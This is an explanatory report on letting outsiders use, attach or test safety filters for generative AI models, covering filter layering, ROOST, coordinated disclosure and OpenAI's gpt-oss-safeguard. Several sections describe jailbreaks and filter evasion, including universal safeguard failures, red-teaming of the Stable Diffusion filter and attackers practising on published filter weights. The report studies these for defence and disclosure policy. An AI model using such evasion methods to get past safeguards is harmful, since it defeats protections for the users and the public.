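# Opening generative AI models to outside safety tools to prevent misuse

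## What it means to open a generative model to outside safety tools

A generative AI model is a program that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request. Its developer is the company or group that builds and trains it, such as OpenAI for the models behind ChatGPT. Developers try to prevent misuse, which is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm or break the law. They do this partly with content-safety tools, software that detects, blocks or reports harmful requests and outputs. Opening a model to outside safety tools means letting people beyond the developer's control use these tools, attach their own, or test the existing safeguards and report where they fail. These outsiders include academic researchers, child-protection charities, firms that sell safety software and businesses that build products on the model.

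Most of the ideas come from two older fields, computer security and online "trust and safety". In computer security, companies have for decades accepted reports of flaws from researchers they do not employ, and many rely on security software whose code anyone can read. Trust and safety departments at online platforms decide what content and conduct a service allows and enforce those decisions. A generative model raises both kinds of problem, because attackers can manipulate it like other software and it can produce abusive content in bulk.

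### The path of a request

People reach a model either through its developer's own product or through a deployer, a business or person that has built the model into another product. A question typed into ChatGPT goes straight to the developer, OpenAI. A deployer usually connects to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, gives Snapchat's chatbot My AI as an example. In 2024, a Snapchat user's message went to Snap, the deployer, whose software sent it to OpenAI's model and returned the answer, so OpenAI did not deal directly with the user.

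François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, distinguish two kinds of safety filter on this path: input filters, which check a request before it reaches the model, and output filters, which check the answer before it reaches the user. Most are machine-learning models. A typical filter estimates how likely the text is to break a policy, and blocks or flags anything that scores above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text, but also more harmless text. The developer and the deployer can each run their own filters on their side of the API, so a request and its answer may pass through four filters in total. Because every check adds delay, François and colleagues suggest a small filter for live traffic, such as the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama Guard, and a slower but better one for reviewing the records afterwards.

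Hash matching software computes a digital fingerprint of a file, called a hash, and looks for it in a database of fingerprints of known illegal material. The Atlantic Council's *Building Open Trust and Safety Tools* (2023) explains that exact matching finds identical copies, while "fuzzy" matching also finds near-copies. Hash matching is used mainly against child sexual abuse material (CSAM), for which bodies such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States keep the databases. François and colleagues point out that the method finds only what somebody has already identified, so it misses new or synthetic images. This is a serious gap for a generative model, because its outputs are new. Hash matching remains useful for checking the files that users upload and the data that developers collect for training.

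A filter of this kind checks one message or file at a time, while account monitoring looks for patterns across many. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts API requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. An organisation that repeatedly crosses the high thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. OpenAI can also hold back an answer to a single user of a deployer's product while it runs further checks, or block that user, but to do so it has to tell the deployer's users apart. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that deployers send a scrambled identifier for each user. OpenAI does not require this, but without an identifier, one user's misuse is more likely to disrupt access for the deployer's other users.

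User reports, which the Atlantic Council calls the most basic means of detection, catch some of what the filters miss. But when people use a model through a deployer's product, their reports tend to stop at the deployer. The reporting feature in Snapchat's My AI sent complaints only to Snapchat. To report a problem to OpenAI, a Snapchat user would have had to find the form on OpenAI's website.

A developer loses much of this control when it publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that result from training. Anyone can then download the model, change it and run it on their own machines. Requests to these copies don't reach the developer, so it can't filter them or monitor users' accounts. Any safety tool between the user and the model is one the deployer added.

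### Three meanings of "third-party access"

The phrase covers three arrangements, and a developer can agree to one while refusing the others.

Outsiders may use the developer's own safety tools. OpenAI offers deployers a free Moderation API for screening content and tells them they may build their own filter instead. Developers can also help people who are not their customers. The Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026) describes a child safety hackathon where OpenAI helped participants test the Moderation API and gpt-oss-safeguard, a safety model with published weights.

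Opening a model can also mean letting outsiders' tools work on it. A deployer can screen messages on its own side of the API without special technical access, and François and colleagues note that people already put closed filters around open models and open tools around closed ones. A tool needs the developer's cooperation if it is to run inside the developer's own product or read more than the text going in and out. Some of these tools come from charities such as Thorn, whose *2026 mid-year update* (2026) reports that 86 companies use its CSAM detection products, though that figure covers companies in general, not AI developers specifically. Others come from commercial vendors. Shulruff, Wright and Lazarus (2025), in *Online Safety Depends on a Growing Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem*, welcome the choice that vendors give young companies, but warn that switching can become too costly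 once a company's whole safety operation depends on one vendor's software.

Finally, outsiders may test the safeguards and report failures, where the model or its filters let through something they should have stopped. The tester need not supply any software for the developer to run. The developer has to open a channel for reports and give some assurance that it will not ban or sue the people who use it.

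The term "third party" is ambiguous. The Center for American Progress uses it for deployers, so its "third-party safeguards" are rules for businesses that build on somebody else's model. Shulruff and colleagues use it for vendors that sell safety products and services. A call for better third-party safety can therefore concern a developer's customers or its suppliers, so it is clearer to name the role: deployer, tool maker or tester.

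### The Center for American Progress reports of 2024

In February 2024 the Center for American Progress published *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level*, an early demand that developers make their safety tools compulsory for deployers. The think tank saw weaker protection in products that reached a model through an API than in developers' own products. Developers trained most models to refuse some requests through either route. In their own products they also added filters that users could not change, but for API products they recommended safety measures and required very few. Microsoft was the main exception, with a compulsory content filter on its Azure OpenAI service. The weaker protection therefore covered API customers, who were expected to bring most of the growth and profit.

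The Center wanted to reverse the default so that filters would be on for every deployer. A deployer that wanted them off would have to justify this to the developer, and even then the developer would keep access to inputs and outputs for a limited time to investigate abuse. Users would be able to report problems to the developer as well as the deployer, because a deployer that is breaking the rules has no incentive to pass on complaints about itself.

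All this means closer supervision of customers, and the Center's examples from earlier platforms show that both loose and strict supervision can cause problems. Facebook's lax monitoring of outside apps led to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Apple approves every app before it enters the App Store, which has brought complaints about competition.

Six months later the Center for American Progress went back to the public policies of six developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta) and found that none had made the changes. It now singled out four priorities:

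- a way for any user to report a violation to both developer and deployer
- content-safety tools that are compulsory and on by default
- standardised transparency reports, with figures for violations and for action against deployers and users
- documentation that helps deployers comply

The companies did better on safety tools than the overall verdict suggests. All six had them, and at least OpenAI, Anthropic and Google provided them for free. But only Microsoft reviewed requests to weaken or turn off its monitoring, which it would consider for seven narrow uses. The Center also defined safety tools broadly. Its definition included replacing the open text box with menus, so that the user of an image generator picks a style and a medium from a list and has less room for abuse.

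The review covered published policies, so it is good evidence of what developers required in writing. It did not count the deployers that had turned their filters off or measure the resulting harm.

Google has since moved the other way on defaults. According to *Safety setting*, an earlier version of Google's guide for deployers, the Gemini API blocked content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe by default. The 2026 version, *Safety settings*, lists the default for Gemini 2.5 and later models as "Off", and *Safety and content filters* lists the same default for customers who use Gemini through Google Cloud. These defaults apply to the adjustable filters, which cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* also describes a layer that deployers cannot disable, which protects against severe harms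 such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons.

OpenAI has narrowed the gap between the two routes, at least for the gravest risks. Its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes automated checks in ChatGPT, in the coding product Codex and in the API, though OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* states that the API's cybersecurity safeguards differ from those in Codex. The Moderation API remains optional. At both companies, the developer requires some protection against catastrophic or plainly criminal uses and leaves much of the rest to the deployer, which is much less than the Center asked for.

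### The Columbia Convening and ROOST

Compulsory filters are of limited use if the available ones are poor or if small deployers cannot run them. More than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists discussed this concern at the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. In the proceedings, François and colleagues call for safety tools that are open (others can inspect and adapt them) and interoperable (they work together).

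The reasons come from their survey of existing tools, which found that different groups had built the same tool several times over, often in incompatible versions. This hurt people working with open models most, because closed models usually come through an API with some safeguards built in. Filters dealt mainly with English text from chatbots. The group found no open benchmark (a public standard test of a model) for child safety.

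François and colleagues address the concern that open safety tools would also help attackers by drawing on experience in cybersecurity and quoting staff of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Security specialists generally hold that publishing defensive tools does more good than harm, partly because adversaries would often get them anyway. The argument carries some weight, but the convening was not neutral, since its hosts had coordinated a 2023 open letter that called openness "an antidote not a poison". The participants also concentrated on accidental harm and on misuse by people with little skill. They set aside attacks by skilled and determined adversaries, who are best placed to exploit a published filter.

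ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit incubated by Columbia, came from the same group of people. It launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 to build and maintain free safety software. François's *Launching ROOST* reported initial funding of $28 million, while Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025) reported $27 million. The founding partners included Google, OpenAI, the chat service Discord and the games platform Roblox.

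Platformer begins the story of ROOST's founding with Smyte, a company that scanned other companies' content for abuse, spam and harassment. Twitter bought Smyte in 2018 and cut off its customers half an hour after announcing the deal. Discord, one of those customers, had to build its own system from scratch, although Snap, Reddit and others had already built the same things privately. The Atlantic Council estimated in 2023 that other companies had bought as many as a third of the trust and safety start-ups of the previous decade. It also expected platforms to spend less on preventing harm than society would want, because they do not bear the full social cost of the harm they host. The Council proposed an institution to look after open tools that their makers could no longer maintain, which is close to what ROOST became.

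ROOST began with three kinds of software: tools to find, remove and report CSAM; classifiers for other harmful content; and basic moderation tools, such as the screens on which human moderators review posts. It does not write content rules, and each platform decides what to forbid. This division of labour is part of its reply to the worry about attackers. ROOST's *Open by Design* argues that its code handles detecting, labelling and routing, and that reading it does not reveal any particular platform's signals and decision rules. This argument is convincing for a routing system but weaker for a classifier with published weights, because those weights determine its decisions.

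By the end of 2025 ROOST had introduced Osprey, an investigation tool donated by Discord, and Coop, a tool for human reviewers, and had worked with OpenAI on the release of gpt-oss-safeguard. ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* lists Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users of Osprey. All three are communication platforms, so their adoption is evidence that platforms want shared tools, but only indirect evidence about developers of generative models. Work on child safety has been slower. François (2025), in *ROOST in Review*, conceded that some of the most urgently needed open tools were still unavailable, and on 10 November 2026 ROOST announced independent research into how accurate CSAM detection tools are.

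### Coordinated disclosure

A report button suits a user who has received one bad answer, but it is less suited to a researcher who has found a weakness that would let anyone obtain such answers, because news of the weakness is dangerous until the developer has dealt with it. The established practice for this situation in computer security is coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker privately and agrees to keep quiet for a set period, called the embargo, while the maker prepares a fix. The details then become public so that other people can protect themselves and learn from the flaw. Secrecy during the embargo keeps the information from attackers, and the end date pressures the maker to finish the repair. Later proposals for AI copy this practice and often add a safe harbour, which is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from account bans, lawsuits or prosecution.

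## Deciding whether opening up would help or harm

Coordinated disclosure is based on the view that a system becomes safer when outsiders examine it. The software industry took decades to accept this view, and people still disagree about how far it applies to a generative model and its filters. They mostly disagree about whether what outsiders learn would be more useful to people who repair safeguards or to people who want to get past them.

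### The case for opening up

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) trace how this became the standard view in computer security in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They accept that hiding a design makes an attack somewhat harder, because the attacker first has to work out how the system works. But they object to relying on secrecy, because a flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it, and secrecy keeps away people who might have reported it while giving the owner a false sense of security.

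*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to apply this to generative AI. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to the public in August 2022 with a filter meant to block explicit images. The filter's code was public, but it listed the forbidden concepts only as strings of numbers, without documentation. The researchers found that all 17 of the main concepts were sexual, so the filter ignored violence and gore. It also blocked some harmless images, including 8 of 15 showing Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none showing Joe Biden in the same scene.

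Rando and colleagues took their recommendations from cybersecurity and applied them to both open and closed models. They recommended that developers document their safety measures openly and publish a regularly updated account of known failures, like the public databases of software flaws. Developers should also have a security policy, provide a dedicated contact for people who report failures, and release models in stages. Stability AI announced a controlled release for researchers but opened the model to everyone 12 days later, and it added the filter only three days before the public release. Rando and colleagues expected careful selection of the training data to prevent more unsafe use than any output filter would.

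The Stable Diffusion team told Rando and colleagues that it had hidden the filter's concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues thought this reason was valid but outweighed by the harm to deployers, who could not tell what the filter left out and so had no reason to add another. The episode is a good reason to document filters but a weaker reason to publish every detail of them, since one sentence stating that the filter covered only sexual content would have told deployers most of what they needed.

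Another argument for opening up is that more people find more flaws. Programmers call this the "many eyes" theory. Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier, who says openness helps only if people actually study the code and its makers fix bugs promptly. Outsiders do find many flaws in AI safeguards. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager, and Adam Gleave, who heads the testing organisation FAR.AI, describe research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of "universal" safeguard failures, meaning ones that work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. They are arguing for better reporting channels, so they have an interest in the result, but finding so many failures suggests that the developers' own testing had missed a lot. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI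 Security Institute have also backed outside testing and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, see payments for reported failures as a promising way to keep safeguards effective.

Schneier's condition that flaws be fixed promptly is harder to meet. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found that, of 264 companies, 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. A finding can't help the defence if it never reaches the developer, and whether disclosure speeds up repairs is a separate question.

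The case for openness is more practical for small deployers, who cannot build good filters themselves. Khan (2025), in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, argues that free shared tools serve organisations priced out of closed systems. Someone must still choose a free filter's threshold, test it and maintain it, and Khan warns that small developers and charities may lack the staff to adapt the tools.

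Outsiders also know things that developers don't. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model's provider cannot identify every risk, because most risks depend on who is using the model and what for. François and colleagues' account of existing filters fits this argument. They note that filters tend to flag too much content about marginalised groups, and too much in some languages other than English, such as German. German speakers will notice the errors in German sooner than developers who don't speak it. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presents a call by 34 authors from machine learning, law, security, social science and policy for developers to support independent researchers. The range of fields is part of the argument, though nobody in this literature has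 measured how many failures a developer misses for lack of such knowledge.

### The case against, and the replies

Attackers can study whatever a developer publishes. A cipher can stay secure after its design is stolen, as Kerckhoffs recommended, because its key is secret and can be changed if it leaks. A safety filter has no separate key, so anyone who has its weights and threshold can test attacks in private as often as they like, without the monitoring that would detect repeated attempts on a live service. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-safeguard made this a practical question.

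Hall and colleagues, who favour openness, admit that the security analogy is weak here. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Publishing the scores that a filter relies on encourages people to write harmful requests that score well. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful merely because people know how it works.

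The argument for secrecy has returned in ordinary software too. In April 2026 Cal.com, a company that makes scheduling software, closed its source code because AI systems had become so good at finding flaws in published code. FOSS Force (2026) quoted its chief executive, Bailey Pumfleet, as saying "Open source is dead". The company was thinking of systems like Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to the OECD's *Cal.com Closes Source Code Due to AI-Driven Security Threats* (2026).

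The UK government reached a different conclusion in its 2026 guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, which tells public bodies to keep publishing code by default. Publication helps attackers a little, but they can also probe a running service, and the greater danger is a weakness that nobody fixes. The guidance still tells teams to keep security thresholds out of public code where they would make an attack materially easier. For a safety filter, this would mean publishing the documentation and perhaps the code, but withholding the live system's settings. That seems sensible, and it accepts part of the case for secrecy.

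Flaws in a model can also be hard to repair. A programmer can usually fix a reported bug in ordinary software by finding and changing the faulty lines. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that because a model learns from data, its flaws are often harder to pin down, yet can be easy to exploit. Google excludes safeguard failures from its disclosure programme for this reason, saying that a fix "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a defender block a whole class of attacks after seeing a few examples. The two sides may be talking about different repairs. Retraining a filter to catch a reported technique can be quick, while removing the model's ability to give the harmful answer may take much longer.

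How quickly a developer can fix a failure also depends on where the model runs. A developer can change a hosted model or filter for everyone at once. Eiras and colleagues observe that it cannot roll back or update weights once it has published them. Attackers can therefore keep using a publicly known failure against every old copy still running.

Opening up could also lead many services to rely on the same safety tool and miss the same misuse, a problem economists and computer scientists call algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that adopts it and still leave society worse off, because everyone who uses it fails on the same cases. If a hundred deployers install the same free filter, an attacker who gets past one can probably get past them all.

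Using different filters may help less than expected, because different models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another set, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same pattern and warns of correlated failures when AI systems supervise one another.

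These experiments used general models on exam questions and, in one case, job applications. There is less evidence on safety filters themselves, and it is more mixed. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three filters' verdicts on the same sentences, using a score on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard scored 0.60 with each other, while Llama Guard was an outlier. The score covers all verdicts, including correct ones, so it doesn't show how many mistakes the filters share, but it does suggest that a deployer can find filters that differ. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that whether models agree "too much" depends on what level of agreement one takes as normal, because many models get hard questions wrong even if they have nothing else in common.

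The objection applies to relying on any single tool, including in a closed system. If a developer refuses outside tools, all its deployers depend on the same filter, which nobody outside can examine. Allowing several tools would reduce the problem. A flaw in a shared tool also needs fixing only once, and every user who updates benefits. But someone has to maintain the tool. Khan recalls the serious flaw in log4j, a widely used open-source component, which showed how much can depend on a few developers.

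A last worry is that developers would relax their own effort if outsiders did the work for free. This is plausible because users can't easily see how safe a model is, so, as Hall and colleagues argue, companies gain little by improving it. A developer could also use the argument that safety is not the provider's responsibility alone as an excuse. But secrecy can have the same effect. The UK guidance warns that keeping code private may reduce the urgency of fixing it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some developers ignore reports because a written record of a known risk could count against them in court. None of these sources measured what developers spend before and after opening up, so the worry is reasonable but untested. The compulsory filters that the Center for American Progress proposed would be one protection against developers doing less.

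### Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a way to weigh these conflicting arguments in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, a language model whose larger versions OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, for example that attackers would build their own model anyway and that defenders need to know about an attack to prepare for it. Shevlane and Dafoe asked when such arguments are true. They considered only deliberate misuse and left aside the other benefits of open research.

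Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication makes little difference to attackers who would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing of it from each other. It also makes little difference to those who can't use it, either because they don't read research or because they lack the other skills and resources an attack requires. The attackers who gain most are capable enough to apply a finding but not to make it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into this zone depends on the form of publication. Ready-made code helps people with little skill, and model weights help people who could not afford to train the model. Defensive knowledge can help attackers as well, since the design of a detector may show how to avoid it.

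Shevlane and Dafoe think a researcher deciding whether to publish should ask what decision the whole field ought to make. Researchers sometimes argue that publishing does no harm because somebody else will soon publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe reject this because everyone could use the same excuse.

For defenders, too, it matters whether they already have the knowledge and whether they can apply it. Disclosure also helps them more if it brings more people to work on a solution, if an effective solution exists, and if that solution can reach everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. They are common enough for attackers to find without help, a programmer can often write a complete fix within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws in locks are much harder to fix after disclosure. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer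 security published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one. The only complete fix was to abandon master-key systems, one building at a time, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe judged AI to be closer to locks than to software, because much AI misuse exploits social habits, which can't be patched. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people are not going to stop recognising each other by voice. Detection offered only partial help. The makers of Grover, a research model that wrote fake news articles, found that once their detector had removed the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe counted this as a reason against making a detector freely available. They added that the defenders would sometimes be large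 technology companies, which would gain less from the publication of an insight because they were the most likely to discover it themselves. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would.

Their main subject was research that attackers could use directly, such as a text generator. A safety filter is a defensive tool, so some of the conditions come out differently:

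| Condition that favours defenders | Ordinary software flaw | Safety filter for a generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers would learn it anyway | Usually | Partly: they can probe a live filter, but not read its weights or threshold |
| Attackers can do little with it | Depends on the flaw | Unlikely if they get the weights, since they can practise on them |
| Defenders would not find it alone | Often | Most likely in languages and subjects that the developer knows poorly |
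| More people work on a solution | Yes, through established channels | Only where the developer accepts reports |
| An effective solution exists | Usually | In dispute |
| The solution reaches everyone | Usually, by automatic update | Yes for a hosted filter, no for old downloaded copies |

The conditions favour disclosure most clearly when a researcher privately reports a failure in a hosted model, because attackers learn nothing during the embargo and a repair takes effect for everyone at once. The conditions least favour publishing the weights of a filter that closely resembles the one the developer relies on. For cases between these two, Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing several forms of release, including sharing some material only among researchers.

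Since 2020, AI that finds flaws has strengthened the cases both for and against disclosing them. Attackers are now more likely to discover a weakness without help, so disclosing it does less additional harm. But less skilled attackers can make more use of what they read, and defenders have less time for repairs. Cal.com and the UK government both considered this development but gave more weight to different sides of it.

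### A worked example with two filters

A small calculation shows how much the benefit of an outside filter depends on whether it resembles the developer's own. Suppose the developer's filter misses 10% of harmful requests and the added filter misses 30%. These figures are invented, but 30% is not pessimistic. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content-moderation models, found that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

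A request gets through only if both filters miss it. If their errors are independent, the added filter misses 30% of the 10% that the developer's filter let past, so 3% of harmful requests get through. If the errors overlap fully, the added filter misses everything that the developer's filter misses, and the figure stays at 10%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between. With miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the misses, the joint miss rate is

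p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

A correlation of 0.25 gives 6.4% here. The highest possible correlation, at full overlap, is about 0.51, because two filters with different miss rates cannot fail on exactly the same requests.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older model with open weights, attacking them separately and together. The strongest, a dedicated guard model, blocked nearly everything. The other six together let through 57.3% of the harmful behaviours that the attacker tried to obtain, although separate tests had predicted 47.3%. The best of the six let through 64.7% on its own. The researchers also tested four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member alone. Much of the overlap in what the safeguards missed seems to have come from Vicuna itself, since some harmful behaviours were easier to obtain from it than others. The result is therefore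 only weak evidence that the safeguards shared blind spots. Either way, a deployer who combines the results of separate tests will overestimate how well the safeguards work together.

Now suppose the added filter is public, and skilled attackers, who make 20% of harmful attempts, can evade it entirely after studying it. The other 80% of attempts face both filters as before, and 3% of them get through, which is 2.4% of the total. If the developer's filter still misses 10% of the skilled attackers' attempts, those add 2 percentage points, for a total of 4.4%. If the skilled attackers have learned enough from the published filter to get past the developer's filter half the time, they add 10 points, for a total of 12.4%, which is worse than the 10% that would get through with no added filter. The added filter does more harm than good if the developer's filter misses more than 38% of the skilled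 attackers' attempts, since 2.4 + 0.2 × 38 = 10.

The break-even point uses "no added filter" as the alternative, which is the right comparison for a small deployer that has the filter only because it is free. A developer that already runs both filters and is deciding whether to publish one should compare the result with 3%, which makes even 4.4% a loss. To make up for that loss without any change to the developer's own filter, outsiders would have to cut the added filter's miss rate on ordinary attempts from 30% to 12.5%. The same arithmetic applies to the worry that the developer will relax its efforts. If the added filter stayed private and the two filters' errors were independent, the developer's own filter could go from missing 10% to missing 33% before the pair did worse than the original filter alone.

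The example assumes that the two filters' errors are independent for ordinary attempts. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the break-even point falls from 38% to about 24%. If they overlap fully, the added filter blocks nothing extra, so any help that publishing it gives attackers is a net loss.

It also assumes that publication causes the developer's filter to miss more. If the skilled attackers would have got past that filter half the time anyway, it would let through 18% on its own, and adding the public filter would still be an improvement. A filter's miss rate can change with the attacker. The guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment let through 3% under one kind of attack and 19% under another.

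The calculation leaves out harmless requests, which each extra filter will sometimes block. It treats every harmful request as equally bad, but skilled attackers may well seek the most dangerous answers, so the 4.4% figure could understate the harm. It also assumes a fixed number of attempts, although some attackers who meet a better filter will move to a model with no filter.

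## Choosing what to open, from a hosted filter to the model's internals

A developer can open up by running a filter on its own servers for others to use, publishing the filter's weights, or letting outside filters check requests and answers on their way through. It can also share records of what accounts do over time, or let outside tools read the activity inside the model. Each option generally gives outsiders more to work with than the one before, and exposes more of the users' messages or the developer's secrets.

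### Hosted filters and downloadable filters

A hosted filter requires the least from the developer. With OpenAI's Moderation API, a deployer sends a message to OpenAI's servers and gets back a verdict, but learns nothing about the filter's weights. The deployer's own software then decides whether to block the message. The check adds a delay of one network round trip plus the filter's running time. It also reduces the privacy of the deployer's users, whose messages go to OpenAI even if the deployer's chatbot runs on another company's model. Little can leak, because the weights stay with the owner. The main drawback is that the deployer depends on the owner, who can change or withdraw the filter at any time, as happened to Smyte's customers.

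Publishing the weights reverses most of this. The deployer runs the filter on its own machines, so users' messages stay there, and it can inspect the filter, retrain it or keep an old version. But it has to pay for the hardware and for people who can operate it. Attackers get the same file, and the developer can't take it back. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* presents this permanence as an advantage, which a small deployer has good reason to welcome, and describes OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard as a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back".

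### gpt-oss-safeguard

Most safety filters learn the rules they enforce only from labeled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers of a traditional filter collect thousands of examples that people have labeled safe or unsafe under a policy, then train the filter to reproduce those labels. If the policy changes, they have to retrain the filter. gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released as a research preview on 29 October 2025, instead takes the policy as part of its input. OpenAI made it by further training its general open-weight models, gpt-oss, and published it in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters.

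To use gpt-oss-safeguard, a deployer first writes a policy in ordinary language. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, wrote one for *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a study it ran with NVIDIA. That policy separates requests for harmful help from harmless mentions of the same subjects, lists nine kinds of violation and gives six worked examples. The deployer then sends the model its policy and the message to judge. The model writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, and then gives a verdict. If the verdict is wrong, the deployer can read the reasoning, reword the policy and try again within minutes. The same model can enforce rules that have little to do with safety. OpenAI's examples are a games forum looking for posts about cheating and a review site looking for fake reviews.

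The verdict is a plain yes or no. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* notes that the model does not produce a calibrated probability, so a deployer has no threshold to adjust and must reword the policy to make the filter stricter. The results therefore depend heavily on how the policy is written. In March 2026, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, OpenAI released ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, which spares small deployers some of the drafting. Filters that read policies can also be sensitive to details that should not matter. *LPG* (2026) reports that the accuracy of filters that give a verdict without writing out their reasoning, such as DynaGuard, changed by up to 7.4 percentage points when the researchers reordered the rules.

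OpenAI tested both sizes against Safety Reasoner, the internal tool whose method they copy, and against several general models. The table gives the results from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). F1 combines precision and recall into one score.

| Model | Every policy judged correctly, internal test | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
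|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (not released) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The 46.3% score is less bad than it looks, because OpenAI's internal test gave the model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model judged it correctly under all of them. OpenAI does not say how many policies it used, but if there were five and the errors were independent, 46.3% would mean getting each one right about 86% of the time. The extra training added 11 to 14 points on this test but only 2 to 4 on the two public ones, where the larger model did no better than the smaller. The 20-billion-parameter version is probably the sensible choice for a deployer with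 one broad policy.

OpenAI says that a traditional filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. It also says the model is too slow and expensive to run on everything a large platform carries. Safety Reasoner has the same speed and cost problem, so for subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast filters to pick out the relevant messages and uses Safety Reasoner only on those. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute in some of OpenAI's launches.

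The technical report describes other limits. The model handles only text. Its reasoning can contain invented statements, including some that do not match the policy it was given, so the reasoning can help with debugging but is not a reliable record of why the model made a decision. OpenAI also tested performance on general exam questions in 14 languages, and the larger model scored 85% in Spanish but only 60% in Yoruba at the highest reasoning effort. These scores do not measure how well the model applies a policy in either language.

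### What OpenAI kept, and the charge of false security

ROOST announced that the release lets everyone study a moderation model "currently used" in important products. OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard more narrowly, as an open version of the approach behind Safety Reasoner. It did not release Safety Reasoner itself, which scored six points higher on the internal test, or the internal policies and small filters that decide what Safety Reasoner examines. Outsiders can therefore study the method but not the system that protects ChatGPT, which limits both what attackers can learn and what independent researchers can check.

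Within a week, Nolan's Fortune article *OpenAI's new safety tools* (2025) reported that some specialists feared the release would give companies a false sense of security. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, said it would help attackers as well as defenders, because people who have the weights can more easily work out how to get past this filter and similar ones. Attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed models too, so the harm might extend beyond the companies that install gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI answered Fortune's questions only by pointing to its announcement and technical report.

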